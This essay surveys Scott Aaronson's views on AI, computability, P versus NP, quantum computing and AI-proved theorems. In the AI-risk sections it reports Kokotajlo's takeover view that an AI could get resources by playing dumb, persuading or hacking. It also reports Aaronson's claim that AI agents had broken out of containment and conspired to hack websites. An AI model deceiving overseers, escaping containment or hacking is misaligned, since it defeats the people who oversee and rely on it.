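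Tool use fits Aaronson's 2020 guess most literally, because a model that writes a short program to multiply two large numbers, runs it and reads the result is calling a subroutine. Written-out reasoning fits less well, because the same network produces it one piece of text at a time. GPT-5, released in 2025, could do both. The answer to Fridman's question is therefore a partial yes. Prediction took the models a long way, but the ones that reason best were also trained with rewards for correct answers. None of this shows whether Aaronson was right about the brain, and Pinker's comparison with children still counts against treating GPT-3 as a model of human learning.

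Improved models soon helped with Aaronson's own research. Willison (2025) quotes him saying that GPT-5 gave him a wrong idea for a proof about quantum complexity classes, apologized when he explained the error, and produced something better after a few rounds. He thought it almost certainly could not yet write a whole paper that was correct and good. The following May, Aaronson (2026) reported in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that an OpenAI model had solved a famous problem in geometry from a single prompt. He asked people who still expected progress to stop what they thought the ceiling would be, and why. The question is reasonable, but he could not have answered it himself in 2020, and failing to name a ceiling in advance is only weak evidence that there is none.

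### Prediction without self-reference

In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, Aaronson recalled that reading Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* when he was young had left him thinking that the secret of intelligence would have a lot to do with self-reference. By September 2026, he wrote, AIs outperformed most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge, and nobody had needed to build self-reference into their networks, hardware or training. They could talk about themselves, just as they could talk about Pokémon or plate tectonics, because they had learned to predict text about everything.

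He concluded that the ideas about intelligence that had held up best were the ones linking it to prediction, and prediction to compression. The link between prediction and compression is mathematical. If a model gives the next word a probability p, an efficient code can store that word in about −log₂ p bits. A word with a probability of one half takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Better predictions therefore make the stored text shorter. A text's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. No algorithm can calculate this for every text, but a good predictor provides an upper limit.

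Aaronson anticipated the reply that self-reference might emerge in language models without anyone designing it, but he doubted that anyone who hadn't grown up with Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about them. A commenter, Alexis Hunt, objected instead that developers use models to supervise the training of other models, and that this is at least a limited kind of introspection from outside.

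Written-out reasoning complicates his argument too. A model solving a hard problem takes its own earlier steps as input and may correct them, and reinforcement learning strengthens this behavior. Aaronson declined to count a model's reading of its own output as self-reference, calling it "just dynamical feedback". That is defensible, since nobody had to give the model a description of itself. But his claim about prediction is strongest for conversation, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 already did well. For difficult reasoning, developers added something to prediction, much as he had guessed they might.

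### From a joke about playpens to "Reform AI Alignment"

Aaronson barely mentioned the dangers of AI in his second conversation with Fridman. He said that not knowing where scaling would stop was amazing and "maybe also the scary part". Earlier, when they discussed whether the universe is a simulation, he had said that a single memory error can let a program out of the "playpen" that confines it. He added that an AI could presumably find such errors, but he did not present this as a danger.

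Aaronson had known for years about the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, who argued that an AI much smarter than people would probably destroy humanity unless someone first worked out how to control its goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Aaronson recalled that around 2008 he had agreed with most of his colleagues that such worries were "comically premature".

*Reform AI Alignment*, which Aaronson wrote in November 2022, five months into his time at OpenAI, divides people who worry about AI into Orthodox and Reform camps, named after the branches of Judaism. The Orthodox, such as Yudkowsky, mainly fear an AI that deceives its makers and takes over within hours or days. The Reform camp, in which Aaronson included himself, worries at least as much about people using AI as a weapon, and about a "slow-moving trainwreck" that everyone sees coming but nobody has the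 incentive to stop. Its members expect to learn more from studying existing systems. They also think the power of intelligence alone is limited, and that a hostile AI would need a stable power supply, ways to act on the physical world and probably human allies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied in the comments that half of the eight contrasts misrepresented the Orthodox view. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often allowed for a takeover lasting months, and that of course an AI would need electricity. He saw the real disagreement as how hard it would be for a clever AI to get what it needed by playing dumb, persuading people or hacking. He gave about a 5 percent chance that humans would destroy the world with AI before AIs could plot on their own, and thought the risk from the AIs themselves was much higher. His reply clarifies the dispute by turning a difference in temperament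 into a question about what an AI could persuade people to do.

### What the 2 percent measures

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson apologized for having been too dismissive of the AI doom scenario. He also defined a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe a person would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 0.02. This became his best-known number on AI risk, but some readers mistook it for his estimate of the risk rather than the amount he would tolerate.

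The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked Aaronson why he thought the probability was "merely" 2 percent. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson replied that he had never said so and that the answer depended on the question. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century from any cause, including nuclear war and climate change, far above 2 percent, and he expected AI to be involved somehow. He put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2 percent. He thought it at least as likely that the race would play a central role in saving humanity.

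Comparisons of people's estimates of the probability of doom nevertheless listed him at 2 percent, alongside others at 10, 30 or more than 90 percent. These numbers may not measure the same thing, since Aaronson's excludes catastrophes that leave survivors and wars in which AI is only one of several causes. He also warned that any attempt to justify his figure would end in "made-up numbers".

His reasons were partly personal, since fearing a mind because it was strange and very smart reminded him of the bullies of his childhood. He also rejected the practical form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. He accepted that a brilliant AI might care only about making paper clips, but thought this would be hard to bring about, because education tends to improve people's goals as well as their abilities. As evidence he cited the Second World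 War, in which the more moral side also attracted the better scientists. This is weak support for a claim about machines, because people start out with some capacity for sympathy that education can build on, and whether an AI would have anything comparable is the point in dispute.

### "The Age of Wonders and Terrors"

On September 15, 2026, a week after news broke that AI had helped solve the Navier–Stokes problem, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that skeptical computer scientists twenty years earlier would have promised to panic once AI agents were breaking out of containment, conspiring to hack websites and solving major mathematical problems. He wrote that all of this had now happened, and that his position was just the skeptical position of 2006, updated for the facts. He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove another theorem.

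Aaronson concluded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in our lifetimes, and that "you and I were *wrong* about it". He would ask himself every day why he had been wrong. His 2022 comment about computing power suggests that it was partly because he had expected human-level AI to require a long series of new ideas, when far fewer were needed.

Aaronson's concession was about how much AI would matter and how soon. He did not adopt Yudkowsky's view that humanity will almost certainly lose. He wrote that there was still "enormous uncertainty" about the rest of our lives, and that much would depend on how well people direct AI's power toward human flourishing.

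## What computers cannot do, and whether brains or AI escape those limits

However much AI improves, it runs on computers, and computers have limits. Aaronson and Fridman discussed two kinds of limits in 2020. Some problems are beyond any computer, even one with unlimited time. For many others, a computer could eventually find the answer, but every known method would take longer than the age of the universe.

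### The halting problem

The standard example of an uncomputable problem is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on the second program's own code and then does the opposite of what the result predicts, so the result would always be wrong.

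The Busy Beaver numbers show how soon this limit appears. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine with n states and two symbols, started on a blank tape, can take before halting. Anyone who knew BB(n) could run an n-state machine for that many steps and, if it was still going, conclude that it would never halt. So no program can calculate BB(n) for every n. In the abstract of his talk *How Much Math Is Knowable?*, Aaronson (2025) reports that an international collaboration had proved that BB(5) is 47,176,870, while the axioms of set theory cannot settle the value of BB(549). A machine of moderate size can search those axioms' consequences for a contradiction and halt if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot prove that it never halts.

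AI has since helped locate this limit more precisely. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, credits Elliot Glazer with the latest in a series of AI-assisted improvements, which lowered 549 to 230.

### Penrose's chain of assumptions

Roger Penrose thinks human brains can do things no computer can. Aaronson read his books as a teenager and admired their audacity. But on the Lex Fridman Podcast he counted at least five or six speculations that would all have to be true for Penrose to be right.

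Penrose's argument needs more than quantum effects in the brain. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, though it may need exponentially more time, so a brain that worked as a quantum computer still couldn't solve the halting problem. Penrose therefore assumes that the undiscovered theory uniting quantum mechanics with gravity, called quantum gravity, involves uncomputable processes. When Aaronson asked him how uncomputable, Penrose wanted the brain to surpass even a computer with a magic device for solving the halting problem. Aaronson said most physicists who study quantum gravity would disagree, because the little they know about it fits a computable universe.

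The new physics would also have to affect the brain. Physicists expect quantum gravity to matter in black holes and at the Big Bang, but they think existing theories fully describe the fundamental physics of a warm, wet brain. For Penrose to be right, the brain would need something like antennae to pick up effects that no experiment has detected.

Penrose also needs quantum mechanics to be wrong. A quantum system can be in a combination of several states, and he proposes that large combinations spontaneously collapse into a single state. Experimenters are trying to test this. Aaronson said that confirming it would be the biggest development in physics for a century, but that Penrose would also need consciousness to influence the outcome of the collapse, because a random collapse would give the mind no special powers.

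Penrose's case for these four assumptions depends on an argument from Gödel's theorem, which he thinks shows that people surpass computers. He concludes that physics must contain whatever makes this possible. The assumptions are therefore not independent. If they were, and each had an even chance of being true, the probability that all four were true would be about 6 percent.

### Gödel's theorem and human insight

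Gödel's theorem implies that a computer working within one consistent formal system for arithmetic can never prove that the system is consistent. Penrose argues that a human mathematician can look at the system from outside and see that it is consistent. If people can do this for every such system, no computer of this kind can match them. The philosopher John Lucas made a similar argument in the 1960s, and Turing had already tried to rebut the idea in 1950.

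One reply to Penrose is that people may not be able to see that a system is consistent. Frege thought his axioms for mathematics were sound until Russell wrote to him in 1902 and pointed out a contradiction. "Maybe Penrose can," Aaronson said, but he doubted that the rest of us can.

The other reply is that a computer need not stick to one system of axioms. An AI could adopt the hypothesis that its axioms are consistent, add this as a new axiom, see what follows, and repeat the process. Gödel's theorem allows this and rules out only a guarantee that the AI will be right each time. Penrose focuses on that missing guarantee. Aaronson answered, as Turing had 70 years earlier, that people have no guarantee either when they adopt a new axiom.

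Penrose could respond that mathematicians correct their mistakes, so we should consider their judgment at its best. But an AI can also drop an axiom that leads to a contradiction. Human judgment would surpass every computer only if it could reliably tell whether a system is consistent, however complicated the system is, and nobody has shown that it can. Without that premise, the Gödel argument gives no reason to accept the unusual physics.

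### P, NP and the price of searching

The second limit is time. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time. Adding two n-digit numbers takes about n steps, and multiplying them by the school method takes about n². NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if every known way of finding one takes exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps.

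Aaronson's example was factoring. Discovering whether a number with thousands of digits has at least three nontrivial divisors might take millions of years. If someone supplies three, a computer can quickly check them by division. The best publicly known method for ordinary computers takes time that grows exponentially with roughly the cube root of the number's length. Aaronson thought intelligence agencies could probably break encryption based on 1,000-bit numbers for a few hundred million dollars, but 2,000-bit numbers would be out of reach if they had no better method.

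Aaronson would bet on P≠NP, meaning that the two classes differ, and joked that physicists would have declared it a law of nature and given themselves Nobel Prizes. He put the chance that P equals NP at 2 or 3 percent, because if he guessed the answers to 50 mysteries of this kind, he would not expect to get them all right. Someone who is 98 percent sure of each of 50 independent guesses should expect one mistake, and has only about a 36 percent chance of a perfect score. This is a good reason to avoid near-certainty about unsolved problems in general, but it uses no evidence about P and NP.

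A practical algorithm for NP problems would break most of the encryption that protects the internet. It could also find the best settings for a neural network. Aaronson's example was to ask for a small network that generates all of Wikipedia. Anyone can check a candidate by running it, so the algorithm would find one if it existed, and repeating the search with ever lower size limits would find the smallest. Mathematicians could also ask for a machine-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and the algorithm would find one if a reasonably short proof existed. Aaronson considered P versus NP the most important of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each, because a fast algorithm could help solve all of them.

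However, a proof that P equals NP might have no practical effect. The computer scientist Donald Knuth likes to conjecture that the two are equal but that the algorithm is too slow to use. It might take n^10,000 steps, or n² steps multiplied by a googol (10^100). Leonid Levin, who helped to found the theory of NP, has already described an algorithm that would solve NP problems efficiently in theory if P equals NP. It runs every possible program in turn, giving each a little more time on every round, and checks any solution a program produces. If one of those programs is fast, Levin's algorithm is slower only by a constant factor, but that factor is astronomically large.

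### What quantum computers add

Quantum computers cannot solve the halting problem or any other uncomputable problem, because an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could simulate them. The state of 1,000 qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, is described by 2^1,000 numbers called amplitudes, and the ordinary computer would keep track of them all.

Aaronson warned on the Lex Fridman Podcast against the common claim that a quantum computer tries every answer in parallel. It can hold a combination of all the answers, but reading out that combination directly yields one at random. Amplitudes can be positive or negative, so a useful algorithm makes the amplitudes leading to each wrong answer cancel and those leading to the right answer reinforce each other. In 1994, Peter Shor found a way to do this for factoring that is exponentially faster than the best known classical methods.

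For most problems in AI and optimization, the known gain is much smaller. Grover's algorithm takes about the square root of the number of steps that an ordinary search needs. It cuts a search of about a trillion steps (2^40) to about a million (2^20), but a search of 2^300 steps still takes 2^150, which is far too many to run. This lets a computer handle problems about twice as large.

Companies and journalists often implied that quantum computers would do much better than this at machine learning. In 2016 Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash seemed to have found an example, a quantum algorithm for recommending products that was exponentially faster than any known classical one. Aaronson asked Ewin Tang, an 18-year-old undergraduate, to prove that no classical algorithm could match it. After a year of trying, she realized that the claim was false. The quantum algorithm relied on storing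 the data in a way that also lets an ordinary computer randomly sample the most informative entries. Because people's tastes follow a limited number of patterns, a small sample is enough for good recommendations. Tang's classical algorithm performed about as well as the quantum one, and researchers soon used her approach to eliminate several other claimed quantum advantages. Aaronson thought that exponential gains for machine learning might still exist, but that nobody should claim one without looking hard for a classical algorithm that matches it.

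### Code-breaking after November 2026

In 2020, Aaronson said it was premature to claim, as presidential candidate Andrew Yang had, that quantum computers could crack any code. Breaking current encryption with Shor's algorithm would take millions of physical qubits, because error correction needs thousands for each reliable one, and Google's device had 53. People could also switch to encryption systems that nobody knew how to break, even with a quantum computer. The best known of these were based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

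The first reason has weakened. Aaronson has since called it a "live possibility" that someone will run Shor's algorithm with full error correction before the 2028 US presidential election, although he would count even a run that only factors 15 into 3 × 5.

Lattice-based encryption faced a more direct challenge on November 30, 2026, when Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that its AI had found for certain structured lattices, whose extra symmetry allows shorter keys. The US encryption standards adopted to resist quantum computers use such lattices. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that the underlying problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. The algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows like n^log n. For n = 256, n^log₂ n is 2^64, whereas the exponential 2^n is 2^256. But after reading Anthropic's paper, Aaronson added that the running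 time also grows exponentially with another quantity, the lattice's rank, a qualification that Tsai (2026) reproduces in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. The threat to encryption may therefore depend on whether anyone can remove that exponential growth.

Aaronson saw no immediate danger, because the attack needs a quantum computer and is impractically slow even on one. He expected cryptographers to fall back on generic lattices, which lack the extra symmetry and need longer keys. His 2020 advice therefore still holds for lattices in general, but not for the versions that engineers preferred. Three days earlier, in *Every call*, Aaronson (2026) had written that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current system survived the new AI mathematicians unscathed. In 2020 he had mainly discussed the danger from better hardware, but by 2026 he also worried about new algorithms.

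### AI as a mathematician

In *The QMA Singularity*, Aaronson (2025) described the first of his papers in which AI supplied a key technical step. QMA is a quantum version of NP in which the proposed solution is a quantum state and the checker may occasionally make a mistake. He and Freek Witteveen wanted to show that a standard approach could not reduce one kind of mistake further than a method Witteveen had recently helped to find. To do this, they needed to limit how long the largest eigenvalue of a matrix could stay extremely close to 1 as a parameter θ changed. GPT-5 eventually proposed adding up 1/(1 − λ) over all eigenvalues λ. This sum becomes huge when any eigenvalue approaches 1, and it is a ratio of polynomials in θ, which limits how it can vary.

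Aaronson thought he and Witteveen would have found this within a week or two without GPT-5. Commenters recognized the expression from other areas of mathematics, and one of them, Phillip Harris, suggested a simpler function. GPT-5 had supplied a known kind of trick when they needed it, which saved time but was far from solving a famous problem. The geometry problem that an OpenAI model had solved by May 2026 was Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Aaronson reported that the model disproved Erdős's conjectured limit.

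On October 6, OpenAI released an AI model's results on 372 open problems. The model had tried about 4,000, spending roughly three hours on each one it solved. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, singled out the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked since about 2009. The conjecture concerns large systems of simple equations in which some assignment of values satisfies 99 percent of the equations. It holds that finding an assignment that satisfies even 1 percent is NP-hard, meaning that a fast method would make P equal NP. The proof implies that for many optimization problems, getting even slightly closer to the best solution than current methods do is also NP-hard. The same release included a proof that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers, and both results limit all computers,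 including those that run AI.

In November a startup, Physical Superintelligence, used an internal Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture implies that for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer needs at most polynomially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) corrected a claim that the proof had ended hopes for quantum supremacy. Shor's algorithm is unaffected, because it exploits a repeating pattern in the data. The result supports what he had told Fridman, that large quantum speedups exist only for special problems. He was pleased to have been right but disappointed that people had not proved it first.

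Anthropic's models then proved the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP≠VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P≠NP. For a two-by-two table of numbers a, b, c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables look just as similar. A fairly small circuit of additions and multiplications can calculate the determinant, but the proofs show that no circuit of polynomial size can calculate the permanent.

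### Why this does not make P equal NP

In 2020, Aaronson gave a machine-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis as his example of what a fast algorithm for NP problems could find. A computer has now found such a proof, but this does not show that P equals NP. To show that, a single algorithm would have to find a proof of at most n symbols whenever one exists, for every statement, in time that grows only polynomially with n. No finite list of successes can establish how an algorithm's running time grows. The algorithm would also have to handle statements of no interest to mathematicians, such as "this 600-digit number has a prime factor beginning with 7". If that statement is true, the factor itself is a short proof, but skill at number theory need not make it easier to find. Famous conjectures may be unusually easy for a system that has learned from centuries of mathematics.

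The results do weaken one intuitive argument for P≠NP. Aaronson had told Fridman that he and most of his colleagues bet against a fast algorithm partly because its consequences would be so enormous, but automatic proofs of great conjectures, one such consequence, no longer seem too good to be true. The better evidence for P≠NP is that decades of research have found no fast algorithm for NP's hardest problems, and here AI has produced evidence in both directions. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P≠NP, with an algorithm that solves a standard NP problem in roughly exp(n/√log n) steps. If n is a million, this reduces the exponent from a million to about 270,000, ignoring constant factors, so the algorithm is still useless at that size. But it showed that many experts had been wrong about a limit of this kind.

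Aaronson (2026) said in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the refutation had lowered his confidence in P≠NP from 97 to 95 percent, and that the proof of VP≠VNP had raised it to 96. His estimate has barely moved since 2020, and the small changes came from results about the difficulty of problems, not from the number of theorems AI had proved.

How much the answer matters to mathematicians has changed. Gödel thought a fast method of finding proofs would let machines take over much of their work, and AI is now taking over some of it without such a method. Mathematicians still have to understand the proofs. Moshkovitz found OpenAI's Unique Games paper almost impossible to read without AI help, and spent weeks studying it with Subhash Khot, who posed the conjecture, and other experts before explaining it in public talks. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved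 the Riemann Hypothesis*, expected that people would need years to digest that proof.

Aaronson gave interviews about the results throughout the autumn, including one with the physicist Brian Greene in New York. He rejected the idea that companies should leave open problems to people, since anyone is free to try to solve them. But he wanted mathematicians to press the companies to behave better and to slow AI progress. He now called P versus NP the "Final Boss" of mathematics and would not guess whether AI would settle it within days or take more than a year. If an AI proves that P≠NP, its proof will show that no algorithm, including the AI itself, can quickly find every short proof.
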